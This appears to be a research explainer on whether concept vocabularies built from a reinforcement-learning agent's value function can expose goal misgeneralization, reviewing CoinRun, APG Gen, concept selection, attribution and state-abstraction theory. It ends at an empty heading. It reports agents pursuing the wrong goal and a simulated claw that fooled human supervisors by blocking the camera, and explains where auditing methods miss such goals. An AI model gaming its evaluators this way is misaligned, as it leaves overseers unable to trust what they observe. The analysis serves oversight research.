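# Can explanation vocabularies derived from an agent's own value function expose misaligned goals?

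## What does it mean to explain an agent in concepts taken from its own values?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for what it does, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Most agents of interest today are neural networks, whose workings are hard to read directly, so researchers look for ways to describe an agent's behaviour in terms a person can follow. Some methods use concepts, which are short descriptions of a situation such as "holding the key" or "next to an enemy". Some of these methods choose the concepts based on the agent's own estimates of future reward, giving two situations the same name if the agent rates them alike and different names if it rates them very differently. The resulting concepts form a value-derived vocabulary. Whether such a vocabulary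 can show that an agent has learned the wrong goal is an open question.

CoinRun, a simple platform game, shows why this is hard to settle. The character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Collecting the coin gave a reward of 10, and nothing else gave any reward. The agent became good at this, but when the researchers moved the coin to random places, it mostly ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Its estimate of future reward was high at the end of the level, with no discernible difference between screens with a coin and screens without one.

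Suppose someone who has never seen the test levels asks for an explanation built from that estimate. Its vocabulary would presumably include a word for the wall, but it might not include one for the coin. The reader might not notice the omission, because "close to the end of the level" sounds like a good description of an agent that is about to collect a coin.

### States, rewards and values

A state is a complete description of the agent's situation at one moment. It often helps to treat a state as a list of features, such as the character's position, the coin's position and the colour of the background. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and gives a reward, which may be zero or negative. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) makes the usual assumption that the next state and reward depend only on the present state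 and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, possibly with some randomness.

A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a later reward count for less by multiplying it by γ once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a coin with a reward of 10 counts for the full 10 if the agent reaches it with its next action. If reaching it takes ten actions, it counts for 10 × 0.9⁹, or about 3.9.

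The value of a state, V(s), is the total discounted reward an agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows its policy, which is the average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. Q(s, a) is the same total when the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy.

*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) illustrates these ideas with a toy problem. Four squares, numbered 1 to 4, form a ring, and the agent can step left, step right or stay. Any action on square 1 or 3 earns a reward of 1, and any action on square 2 or 4 earns nothing. The best policy is to stay on an odd square and step off an even one. Under this policy, with γ = 0.9, square 1 is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and square 2 is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Q gives a separate value for each action on a square. On square 1, staying is worth 10 and stepping right is worth 1 + 0.9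 × 9 = 9.1.

Real agents have to estimate the value of a state from experience, and the estimate may be wrong for states they have never visited. So a state's true value, which is the expected total of the reward the designers intend, can differ from its learned value, which is the trained agent's estimate.

In many agents, a critic estimates value and a separate actor chooses actions. The two learn together, with the actor learning to prefer actions that the critic's estimates favour, but they can end up disagreeing, as they did in the CoinRun agent. An explanation built from the critic therefore describes how the agent scores situations, and only indirectly how it chooses actions.

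### Sorting states into groups

A state abstraction partitions states into groups, so that every state belongs to exactly one group, and treats each group as a single state. Abel gives the example of an agent walking down a wide hallway to an exit at the far end. The agent's sideways position doesn't affect how far it has to go, so the abstraction can drop that coordinate and keep only progress along the hall. Abstraction is meant to discard information, and the difficulty is choosing which information to discard.

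On the ring of four squares, the question "is the number even?" gives the groups {1, 3} and {2, 4}. This grouping loses nothing important, because the squares within each group have the same value for every action. The question "is the number divisible by three?" gives {3} and {1, 2, 4}. An agent that sees only these groups must do the same thing on squares 1, 2 and 4. Its best option is to keep walking in one direction until it reaches square 3, so it leaves square 1, where it should have stayed. Raman and colleagues report that this lowers the agent's value from 9.5 to 9.1, figures that match the average over the four starting squares when γ is 0.9.

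One abstraction is finer than another if it never merges states that the other keeps apart; the other is then coarser. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) gives the formal version. The finest possible abstraction of the ring has four groups of one square each, and the coarsest has a single group of four. The abstractions given by the two questions above are not comparable, because evenness merges 1 with 3, which divisibility by three separates, while divisibility by three merges 1 with 2, which evenness separates. Asking both questions gives the groups {1}, {3} and {2, 4}, which is finer than either abstraction alone.

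So an extra question can split groups but never merge them. But a partition with more groups is not always finer. The partition {1, 2}, {3}, {4} has more groups than the even/odd partition, yet it puts squares 1 and 2 in the same group, while the even/odd partition separates them.

The same idea can be used to test whether an abstraction uses a particular feature. If a second abstraction, which records everything about a state except that feature, is finer than the first, then the first puts any two states that differ only in that feature in the same group, and so does not use it. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, uses this test to choose which features to carry over from one task to another, although its printed definition has "relevant" where it should have "irrelevant".

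### Concepts, and why the list is short

The questions about the four squares are already concepts in this literature's sense. Raman and colleagues define a concept as a function that returns 0 or 1 for each state, which is a yes-or-no test. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) uses the same kind of concept, supplied by users. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, these might be "on a ladder" or "next to the skull", and a trained classifier for each one detects whether it holds in a given state. A list of k concepts sorts states into at most 2ᵏ groups. A vocabulary is therefore a state abstraction with names attached, and everything about finer and coarser abstractions applies to it.

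*State2Explanation* (2023) proposes that a good concept should rest on human knowledge of the domain, relate to the goal of the task, and apply across many situations. The second requirement is awkward here because it presumes that everyone agrees on what the goal is. A value-derived vocabulary replaces the judgement of what is relevant to the goal with a measurement, counting a distinction as relevant when it changes the learned value. The two standards should mostly agree for an agent that has learned the right goal, but there is no reason to expect them to agree for the CoinRun agent.

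Any vocabulary that a person can use must leave a great deal out. Ten yes-or-no concepts can distinguish at most 1,024 groups of situations. The mazes in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) are only eight squares by eight, but one agent and one object can be placed on such a grid in up to 64 × 63 = 4,032 ways, before counting wall layouts, colours or shapes. More concepts would improve coverage, but Raman and colleagues warn that a longer list can be harder to interpret. Sreedharan and colleagues go further and explain a failed action by naming a single missing condition, based on social science findings that good explanations are selective.

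A list of concepts can also be too short to explain why an action failed, and a program can sometimes detect this. The method in *Bridging the Gap* starts with all the concepts that were absent when the action failed. It then samples other states in which the same action works and removes any concept that is absent there too. If no concepts remain, the list cannot explain the failure, and the program reports that the list is incomplete. The check needs a simulator to show which actions fail, so the evidence comes from outside the list.

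### Pursuing the wrong goal competently

The CoinRun agent was trained on a correct reward, which it received only for getting the coin. Langosco and colleagues call the reward that the designers want maximised the intended objective, and the reward that the agent's behaviour appears to maximise the behavioural objective. In CoinRun, the behavioural objective is something like "get to the right-hand end". Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent trained on a correct reward meets new conditions and still acts capably, but gets little reward because it is pursuing a different objective.

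The word "appears" matters in that definition because more than one objective can fit the same behavior. Running to the right and running to a wall look identical as long as the wall is on the right and solid. The definition also doesn't assume anything about what is inside the network. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) say outright in *Goal Misgeneralization* that the agent need not represent a goal internally or have any desire to pursue it.

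During training the coin and the wall were always in the same place, so an agent that sought the wall earned exactly as much reward as one that sought the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that even when some training situations distinguish two goals, a policy that pursues the wrong one can still be approximately optimal by the standard measure if those situations are rare enough. Something other than reward then determines which goal the agent learns. In Brown and Young's maze experiments, which covered more than 100 training sequences, it was how salient a feature was to the network, and shape tended to matter more than colour.

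People often confuse goal misgeneralization with a different fault, a badly written reward. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) call a reward misspecified to the extent that it fails to match its designers' preferences. They cite a simulated claw that was supposed to grasp a ball while human supervisors judged its success on camera. It learned to place itself between the ball and the camera so that it looked as if it was grasping the ball, and the supervisors rewarded it. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent that exploits a bad reward scores well on that reward, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on the reward that trained it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that one system can have both problems.

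Incompetence is a different failure from pursuing the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that must visit coloured spheres in a particular order and that trained alongside an expert bot which knew the order. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one spot, which is a failure of capability. When they paired it with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it still navigated the obstacles skilfully, but it pursued the wrong goal, following the bot from one penalty to the next even though it could observe the penalties. Their definition also requires the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning, whereas Langosco's does not.

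### Two errors to look for

In a simplified version of CoinRun, the coin and the wall are each either one step or ten steps away, the path is clear, and γ = 0.9. Suppose the critic has learned to score the distance to the wall perfectly but has learned nothing about the coin.

| Coin | Wall | True value | Learned value | Seen in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step away | 1 step away | 10 | 10 | yes |
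| 1 step away | 10 steps away | 10 | 3.9 | no |
| 10 steps away | 1 step away | 3.9 | 10 | no |
| 10 steps away | 10 steps away | 3.9 | 3.9 | yes |

The agent's value estimate is exactly right in every state it visited during training. In other states, it is wrong in two ways. The distance to the coin is an ignored feature, because it changes the true value but not the learned value. "The wall is near" is a spurious concept, because it changes the learned value but not the true value. The true value partitions these four states by their distance to the coin, while the learned value partitions them by whether the wall is near, and neither partition is finer than the other.

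Both errors occur here because the wall replaced the coin in the agent's values, but either can occur alone. An agent that values coins correctly but also values walls without good reason has a spurious concept, though it ignores no relevant one. An agent may also ignore a hazard it never met in training without valuing something else in its place.

Many omissions are also harmless. The colour of the background affects neither the learned value nor the true value, so a short vocabulary should leave it out. Distinguishing a harmless omission from a feature that affects the true value but that the agent ignores requires some knowledge of the true value, which a method that selects concepts by learned value alone doesn't use.

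## How is a vocabulary built from a learned value function?

Every method of this kind needs candidate concepts and a rule for discarding most of them. A feature can be missing from the explanation because nobody listed it as a candidate or because the rule discarded it, and an auditor needs to know which. The absence of "coin", for example, is evidence about the agent only if "coin" was a candidate and the rule discarded it because the agent's value estimate never changed with it.

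### Splitting states on the features that move the value

Topin and Veloso (2019) give the most direct construction in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, APG Gen, produces an Abstract Policy Graph, a diagram of groups of states with arrows showing how the agent moves between them. Its inputs are a policy that always picks the same action in a given state, the policy's value function V, and a set of recorded transitions, each with a state, an action and the state that followed. The transitions can be left over from training. Each state must also be described by yes-or-no features, which someone has to write if the environment doesn't supply them. The algorithm uses these features only to sort states into groups, and the value network still takes its original input.

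APG Gen first throws out every transition in which the recorded action differs from what the finished policy would do. It sorts the rest by action, which gives one pile of states per action. Then, for each feature in each pile, it computes an importance:

I = (q₀ − q₁) · √(p₀p₁)

Here q₀ is the average learned value of the states in the pile that lack the feature, and q₁ is the average for those that have it. p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the pile that lack and have the feature. The sign of the importance gives the direction of the effect, but the algorithm uses only the size. It finds the pile and feature with the largest importance, splits that pile in two on that feature, and recomputes the importances. The feature is constant within each half, so its importance there is 0. The algorithm stops when no feature in any pile has an importance above a threshold, ε. Each remaining pile becomes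 a node of the graph, and the weight of an arrow is the share of transitions that lead from one node to the other.

The same paper illustrates the arithmetic with a small production task. The agent wants to make item 1, which requires items 3 and 4. Making item 3 uses up an item 4, so the agent has to make item 4 twice. Item 2 isn't useful for making item 1. Every step gives a reward of -1 except the one that makes item 1, and there is no discounting.

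| Items held | Next action | Value |
|---|---|---|
| neither 3 nor 4 | make 4 | −3 |
| 4 only | make 3 | −2 |
| 3 only | make 4 | −1 |
| 3 and 4 | make 1 | 0 |

Each row stands for two states, one with item 2 and one without. Sorting by action puts the first and third rows in the same pile. If each state counts once, the importance of "has item 3" in that pile is (−3 − (−1)) × ½ = −1, with a magnitude of 1. For "has item 2", both averages are −2, so the importance is 0 and the algorithm rightly never splits on it. The whole plan depends on item 4, but the algorithm never splits on it either, because sorting by action has already separated the states that have it from those that don't. To see that item 4 matters, a reader has to look at what the states in each pile have in common.

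The threshold ε needs more care than Topin and Veloso suggest. They set it to the smallest gap in value between the best and second-best actions, which is 1 in this task. The algorithm splits only when a feature's importance exceeds ε. The feature that separates states worth −3 and −1 has an importance of exactly 1, so those states stay together. They interpret importance as the expected change in value when the feature flips, but that change is 2 here. The importance is at most half the difference between the two averages, because the factor √(p₀p₁) is never more than ½.

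The gap is much wider for rare features. A feature present in 1% of a pile's states that shifts the average value by 10 has an importance of 10 × √(0.99 × 0.01), or about 0.995, so it also falls below a threshold of 1. The threshold can therefore exclude rare hazards, which someone checking an agent for safety would want named.

Topin and Veloso tested APG Gen on randomly generated tasks of this type, using 100 tasks for most measurements. In tasks with 15 items, and so 32,768 states, they gave the algorithm only some of the states and checked whether it correctly identified which features were important in a given state. It did so more than 93% of the time with a tenth of the states and 98.7% of the time with four fifths of them. Its predictions of the agent's future actions were consistently correct in tasks that involved no chance, but in tasks that did involve chance, accuracy fell steadily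 the further ahead it predicted. The graphs also stayed small, with the number of groups growing more slowly than the number of items as the tasks grew from 32 states to more than a billion.

These results are good, but they come from agents whose value functions were correct. The researchers computed each value function by value iteration, an exact method, and ran it until the values stopped changing. The learned and true values were therefore the same, so the experiments don't show what the graph looks like when they differ.

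Topin and Veloso propose using the graph to check that an agent's behaviour does not depend on certain features. They describe the agent as "oblivious" to any feature outside a group's description, as long as the features in the description stay fixed. This could help find a wrong goal, because someone who knows that coins ought to matter could notice that "coin" is missing from the graph. But a feature assigned no importance can still influence the agent, so its absence from the graph doesn't prove that the agent ignores it.

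### A feature can matter and score zero

Suppose an agent's learned value is 10 when exactly one of two features, A and B, is present, and 0 otherwise. The four combinations are equally common, and the agent takes the same action in each.

| A | B | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 0 |
| present | absent | 10 |
| absent | present | 10 |
| present | present | 0 |

The states with A have an average value of 5, and so do the states without A. The difference is 0, so A has an importance of 0, and the same calculation gives 0 for B. APG Gen therefore stops immediately with a single group, which contains both states worth 0 and states worth 10, and names neither feature. Splitting on A anyway would have given B an importance of 5 in each half, but the algorithm evaluates features one at a time, so it never makes that split. The same failure occurs whenever the agent needs two things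 to match, such as a key and a door that can each be red or blue.

*The Feature Importance Ranking Measure* (Zien, Krämer and colleagues, 2009), the source of the formula, offers a remedy by allowing any function of the input to count as a feature, including combinations. If the list of candidates contains "exactly one of A and B", that feature has an importance of 5. But someone has to think of adding it. A list of 44 features has 946 possible pairs, and a list of 228 has 25,878, not counting triples or the different ways of combining a pair.

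The measure can also err in the other direction, by crediting a feature that the model doesn't use. Zien and colleagues intended this. In one experiment, they planted the sequence GATTACA in random strings of DNA, usually with one letter changed, and trained a classifier to detect it. The classifier relied mostly on shorter fragments, and its weights for the full sequence were erratic. The importance measure still picked out GATTACA, because the full sequence tends to occur with the fragments. This is the right answer for a biologist, but it can mislead someone who wants to know what a model responds to. In their extreme case, the model uses only one of two almost perfectly correlated inputs, but both get nearly the same importance.

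The coin and the wall in CoinRun's training levels were a pair like that. A feature's importance depends on both the agent and the recorded states, so a vocabulary built from training recordings may differ from one built from recordings of levels where the coin has moved.

### Choosing concepts as a set

Raman and colleagues developed Decision-Relevant Selection for a different purpose, to train a new agent that sees its situation only through a short list of concepts, so that a person can follow its reasoning. They use the values and actions of an ordinary agent to choose the list.

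The candidates come from a bank of K human-readable concepts, which people can write or a language model can generate. In the experiments, most concepts were thresholds on measurable quantities, such as whether a ball's horizontal velocity is below −1. CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, had 12 concepts. MiniGrid, a grid world with a key and a door, had 44, and the Atari game Pong had 228.

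To decide which concepts to keep, the method compares states in pairs. The Q-distance between two states is the largest difference in Q between them for any single action. On the ring of four squares, squares 1 and 2 differ most for "stay", which is worth 10 on square 1 and 8.1 on square 2, so their Q-distance is 1.9. Squares 1 and 3 have a Q-distance of 0. The abstraction error of a list of concepts is the largest Q-distance between any two states that the list does not distinguish. "Is the number even?" has an error of 0, and "is the number divisible by three?" has an error of 1.9 because it merges squares 1 and 2. A small error limits how much reward the new agent can lose.

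An optimisation program then picks at most k concepts from the bank. It counts a pair of states as separated only if at least one chosen concept differs between them, and it minimises the total Q-distance of the unseparated pairs. The chosen concepts must also separate at least 75% of the sampled pairs in which the original agent acts differently. If no choice of concepts can do that, the program lowers the threshold in steps of five percentage points. Raman and colleagues prove that a version of this program that must separate pairs strictly in order of Q-distance achieves the smallest abstraction error possible with k concepts. They dropped the ordering rule in their experiments because performance was better without it, so the proof doesn't cover the lists in those experiments.

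The program can handle the exactly-one-of-two pattern because it scores whole lists of concepts. If the Q-values differ in the same way as the values in the table above, keeping only A leaves two merged pairs with a distance of 10 each, while keeping both A and B leaves none. The program would therefore select both if the list had room for two concepts.

The method can't find anything outside the concept bank. Before it compares any values, it treats all sampled states that agree on every one of the K concepts as a single state. In Pong, this reduced 200,000 steps of play to 1,951 distinct states. If the bank has no concept for some feature, the method merges states that differ only in that feature before it uses any Q-distances.

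Raman and colleagues compared their method, Decision-Relevant Selection, with three simpler ones. The first chose concepts at random, the second chose concepts that vary a lot between true and false, and the third ("greedy") chose concepts that individually explain the most variation in Q. With each method, they kept a quarter of each concept bank and trained a new agent on the resulting list, repeating everything with six random seeds. When the new agent could read its concepts without error, Decision-Relevant Selection gave the highest reward in four of five environments. It beat the best of the other methods by 159% in CartPole, 44% in a simulation of insulin dosing, 28% in MiniGrid and 5% in the Atari game Boxing.

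In Pong, the method did poorly when the agent could read the concepts perfectly. But when a neural network had to recognise the concepts from images and made some mistakes, the method and a variant that allows for such mistakes were best or close to best in all four environments tested, including Pong. The researchers say the Pong concepts are better able to make use of uncertainty, but they don't test this, and it is odd for a list to compare worse with others when the agent reads it without mistakes. A quarter of the Pong bank is 57 concepts, which is a lot to read as an explanation.

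All of these figures measure the new agent's reward, so they show that the lists are useful for acting, but not whether they describe the original agent. In MiniGrid the method kept 11 concepts. On average, these included three of the four concepts for the direction the agent was facing, one of the five for the key's vertical position, and none of the five for its horizontal position. An agent that has to walk to a key presumably has some use for both coordinates, so the horizontal position was probably left out because other concepts separated more pairs. When the number of concepts is fixed, a concept can be absent because the agent's values don't depend on it or because other concepts were more useful to include, and the list looks the same either way.

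A further obstacle for an auditor is that Raman and colleagues estimate the Q-values with a separate network instead of taking them from the original agent's critic. The network's update assumes the best available action at the next step, regardless of what the original agent would do. The Q-values are therefore closer to an estimate of which actions are worth taking under the reward than to a record of what the agent values. The two should be similar for a near-optimal agent, but they could differ for one that pursues the wrong goal. In MiniGrid, the new agents reached the best possible reward even when the original policy had only 100,000 steps of training. This is useful for building new agents, but a vocabulary meant to expose a faulty agent should change when the agent does.

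### Taking the candidates from the network

Both of these methods can choose only from features that a person or a program has listed in advance. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) took candidate features from inside the agent, a neural network they trained on CoinRun for about two billion steps. Since the coin is the only reward, the network's value output is in effect its estimate of the probability of finishing the level, slightly discounted for delay.

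They worked with the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which process the image. For each screen, they divided the value estimate among the units of that layer, a procedure called attribution. Their version raises all the layer's activations together from zero to their actual levels in ten steps, and measures how sensitive the value output is to each unit at each step. A unit's share is its activation multiplied by the average of these sensitivities. Apart from numerical error, the shares add up to the difference between the value estimate and what it would be if all the layer's activations were zero. A positive share means the unit raises the value estimate, and a negative share means it lowers it.

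They did this for a few thousand screens and compressed the results into a small number of recurring patterns. To find out what each pattern meant, they looked at the pieces of screen that activated it most strongly. They then labelled it by hand, using labels such as "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle" and "enemy moving left".

Nobody had to guess beforehand which features the agent might use, but the filtering was still heavy. Units that respond strongly but have little effect on the value tend to drop out, as intended. The researchers also left out the other layers because they found those layers' features much harder to interpret. Patterns that nobody recognises can't be given useful names.

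Hilton and colleagues then tested the labels directly by editing the network's weights to remove the buzzsaw pattern and running the agent on 10,000 levels. The share of levels it failed because of a buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while failures from other causes barely changed. The label was therefore right in that the pattern helped the agent avoid buzzsaws. But when they left the network unedited and made the buzzsaws invisible, the agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the vocabulary had missed.

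The most interesting label here is "coin", because Langosco and colleagues found an agent in CoinRun that ignored the coin. In the network that Hilton and colleagues studied, coins usually contributed positively to the value estimate. The estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% for one step because the network misidentified a yellow-brown background shape as a coin. A reader might conclude that this agent's goal was to reach coins.

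The researchers caution that the network can divide value between coins and long walls in different ways with much the same effect, because both appear at the end of every level. If the value should rise by 2% when the end comes into view, the network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. The size of the coin's share on the training levels therefore reveals little about what the agent would do if the two were in different places, and the presence of "coin" in a value-derived vocabulary doesn't establish whether the agent is pursuing the coin.

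The variety of training levels also affected whether the network had interpretable features to name. When Hilton and colleagues trained a network on only 100 levels, its value estimate rose smoothly during each level, as if it had memorised the time remaining, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects. They suspect that features become interpretable only at the level of detail at which the training environment varies, but call this hypothesis highly unproven.

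### Showing situations instead of naming features

Another family of methods uses no list of features. A critical-state summary shows a person a few situations in which, according to the agent's Q-values, the choice of action matters most. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, define the importance of a state as the highest Q for any action minus the lowest. Their program monitors the agent over 50 games and keeps five 40-step clips around the states with the largest gaps. A variant avoids near-identical clips. Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, still use this measure, calling a state critical when the gap between its highest and lowest action scores exceeds a threshold.

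Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, measure how critical a state is by the gap between its highest and average Q, instead of its highest and lowest. This gives much less weight to a state where only one action is bad. If four actions are worth 10 and a fifth is worth 0, the gap between best and worst is 10, but the gap between best and average is only 2. If one action is worth 10 and the other four are worth 0, the gaps are 10 and 8. In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues took the most critical tenth of 10,000 driving steps, grouped those states into ten clusters using the network's last hidden layer, and showed people the most critical state from each cluster.

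The candidates here are whole situations that the agent encounters, and the person watching has to work out what they have in common. The filter removes every situation in which the agent rates its actions about equally. For example, a car that has never learned that red lights matter may rate braking and driving on about equally near a red light, in which case no clip of a red light appears. Amir and Amir warn that low-quality agents may fail to recognise states that people would consider important, and suggest combining the judgements of several agents.

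Summaries like these help people judge skill. In two experiments with 40 and 48 participants, Amir and Amir found that people picked the better of two Pac-Man agents more often after watching the selected clips than after random ones. But the agents differed in competence because they had trained for different lengths of time, and the experiments did not include a competent agent with the wrong goal.

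Missing situations are harder for people to notice than wrong actions. Huang and colleagues showed 72 people made-up summaries of an agent playing Pong. Some left out a critical state, as if the agent had not learned that it mattered. People who saw the incomplete summary trusted the agent no less than people who saw the complete one, and were just as willing to deploy it. They took control from it slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. A summary that showed the agent doing the wrong thing lowered trust sharply.

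In the driving experiment, which had 60 participants, critical states helped people tell a weaker policy from a better one, and participants took control from the weaker policy more often. Two of the weaker policy's critical states were not really critical, and the others tended to be simpler scenes. Either difference may have helped participants identify it. Both differences were visible on the screen, but when an agent has overlooked something, the evidence can't appear there.

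Huang and colleagues also raise the case that matters most for goal misgeneralization, in which an agent performs very well in training but its critical states make no sense. They suspect that such an agent will fail in situations outside its training, but leave the question open.

*Value Alignment Verification* (2020) explains why comparing the agent's critical states with a person's own is an unreliable check. Many different reward functions lead to the same behaviour. For example, doubling every reward doubles every gap in Q without changing which action is best, so a threshold that suits one agent may be meaningless for another. The paper instead proposes finding the critical states using the tester's values, putting the agent in those states, and checking whether the action it chooses is also best by the tester's values. The test then includes the red light even if the car hasn't learned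 that it matters.

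## What does each kind of state abstraction keep and discard?

The methods described so far treat two situations as the same when some quantity agrees in both, but they don't all use the same quantity. APG Gen compares the agent's action and the value of the state. Decision-Relevant Selection compares Q for every action. The attribution method for CoinRun uses only the value of the state. The choice of quantity limits which distinctions can reach the vocabulary. Li, Walsh and Littman worked out the consequences of five such choices in 2006, in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal name for the kind of task described so far.)

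### Five conditions for merging states

Abel restates the five conditions formally. In plain words, from finest to coarsest, they are:

| The grouping preserves | Two states may merge only if | The groups still reveal | The groups no longer reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step model | every action earns the same reward in both and has the same chance of leading to each group | rewards, movement between groups, and the value of any policy that acts on the groups | details that affect neither reward nor movement between groups |
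| Q for every policy | every action has the same Q in both, whatever policy follows | how well any of those policies would do | when the reward arrives and which group comes next |
| Optimal Q | every action has the same Q in both if the best policy follows | the best action and the cost of any single mistake | how the states compare under worse policies |
| Optimal action and value | both have the same best action and the same value under the best policy | the best action and what it is worth | the cost of a mistake |
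| Optimal action only | the same action is best in both | the best action | how good the situation is |

A grouping that meets the condition in one row also meets the conditions in every row below, so each row allows at least as much merging as the row above it. This holds only if "every policy" means every policy that treats merged states alike, because a policy that acts differently in two merged states can give them different futures even when their one-step models match. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) makes that assumption explicit.

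Hutter also gives a small example of how the first two rows differ. The agent's actions make no difference in this example, so all policies have the same value. With γ = 0.9, one state gives a reward of about 0.24 and then leads to its own group or a better one with equal chance. Another state gives no reward but always leads to the better group. Both states have value 4.74. A grouping that preserves Q may therefore merge them, while one that preserves the one-step model has to keep them apart. If they are merged, someone who sees only the groups can't tell a small reward now from a better position later.

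An abstraction that preserves Q-values only for the best policy, rather than for every policy, hides hazards that a good agent avoids. Suppose two corridors lead to the same exit, but one has a pit beside the path halfway along. Each action has the same optimal Q at both entrances, because an agent that follows the best policy from then on walks past the pit. An agent following a clumsier policy sometimes falls in, so that policy's Q differs between the entrances. The squares next to the pit still stand out under optimal Q, because a sideways step there has a low optimal Q.

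*State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) gives the coarsest condition. It calls a feature policy irrelevant if some optimal policy does not depend on it. In one test case, a taxi on a five-by-five grid has to collect a passenger from one of four stops and drive to another. While the passenger is waiting, the destination does not affect where the taxi should go next. Jong and Stone detected this statistically from 25 separate training runs. Once the passenger is aboard, the destination matters everywhere except on four squares, where driving north is right whatever the destination. But some trips are longer than others, so the destination affects the taxi's expected reward from the start. A grouping of states that preserves value therefore has to distinguish destinations even while the passenger waits.

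### One grid world, three lists of features

Walsh and colleagues designed a grid world in which three of the conditions keep different features. Each state consists of a position (X and Y) and two numbers, Color and Counter, which each run from 0 to d − 1. Two of the four actions change only these numbers. CounterUp adds 1 to Counter and costs 1. ColorUp adds 1 to Color and costs 1 plus the current value of Color. Both numbers return to 0 after d − 1.

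| The grouping preserves | Features it keeps |
|---|---|
| Optimal Q | Color, Y, X |
| Optimal action and value | Y, X |
| Optimal action only | X |

All three groupings drop Counter because the penalty for CounterUp doesn't depend on it. Under these rules, even a grouping that preserves the one-step model could drop it. Color affects the penalty for ColorUp, and therefore that action's Q-value, so a grouping that preserves optimal Q must keep it. But the best policy never uses ColorUp, so a grouping that preserves only the best action and its value can drop Color. Y changes the expected reward but not the best action, so only the grouping that preserves the best action alone drops it. With d = 10, each grid square has 100 combinations of Color and Counter. Preserving optimal Q leaves ten groups per square, and preserving the optimal action and value leaves at most one.

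These lists leave out a feature when states that differ only in that feature always merge. Jong and Stone point out that testing features one at a time can mislead. If a state records the same fact twice, each copy is irrelevant given the other, but the two together are not. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin and the wall were nearly such copies, so an auditor who tested "coin" there while "wall" was still on the list could find "coin" irrelevant even for an agent that pursues coins and doesn't care about walls.

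### Planning and learning with the groups

These conditions were meant for solving tasks faster, so the theory asks whether an agent that sees only the groups can still find the best policy. In planning, a program treats each group as one state of a smaller task, with rewards and transitions averaged over its members. It solves that task and applies the resulting policy to the original one. In Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate of Q for each group and action. After every step it moves the estimate towards the reward it received plus γ times the best estimate in the next group. Walsh and colleagues summarise the results from 2006:

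| The grouping preserves | Planning | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| One-step model, Q for every policy, or optimal Q | finds an optimal policy | converges to an optimal policy |
| Optimal action and value | finds an optimal policy | may never converge unless the agent explores by a fixed policy, but the action with the highest estimate is optimal either way |
| Optimal action only | can find a worse policy | can converge to a worse policy |

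Jong and Stone illustrate the failure in the last row with what amounts to a two-move game. On the first move, action A gives a reward of 0 and leads to a room where both actions give 3. Action B gives 1 and leads to a room where A gives 0 and B gives 1. Starting with A yields 3 in total, while starting with B yields at most 2. B is a best action in both rooms (tied with A in the first), so a grouping by optimal action may merge them. Both opening moves then seem to lead to the same place, and B looks better because its immediate reward is higher.

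The merged states can still express the best policy, which is to play A and then B, but the agent can't discover it from experience that mixes the two rooms together. Jong and Stone credit McCallum with the general point that the distinctions an agent needs to represent a good policy may not be enough to learn one. Walsh and colleagues cite McCallum's 1995 work on "utile distinctions" as an example of preserving the optimal action and its value. The difference between representing a policy and learning one probably explains why Abel's thesis has a table that lists no loss of value for grouping states by optimal action, but also a theorem that such a grouping doesn't always preserve the optimal policy. Abel defines the loss using the best policy that the groups can express, and the theorem concerns the policy that planning with the groups produces.

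Hutter shows the same failure with two states and an agent that counts only immediate reward. One action gives a reward of 1/6 in the first state and 1 in the second. The other gives 0 and 1/2, so it is worse in both. But the better action always leads to the first state, where rewards are low, while the worse one leads to each state half the time. If a program merges the two states and compares long-run average rewards, the worse action looks better, with an average of 1/4 against 1/6. The example works for any discount factor γ below 0.4. Hutter proves that the problem disappears if merged states must also have the same optimal value.

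An explanation vocabulary can therefore be detailed enough to reproduce every action an agent takes but too coarse to show why those actions are best.

Estimated values can also cause the opposite problem, separating states that should be merged. In one of Jong and Stone's training runs, two actions that both yield a reward of 3 had learned values of 3.00 and 2.60. These estimates make the best action appear to differ between the two rooms, so the feature distinguishing them looks necessary. The agent had explored enough to find an optimal policy but not enough to estimate every Q-value accurately, which Jong and Stone expect to be common in practice.

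### Grouping by value alone

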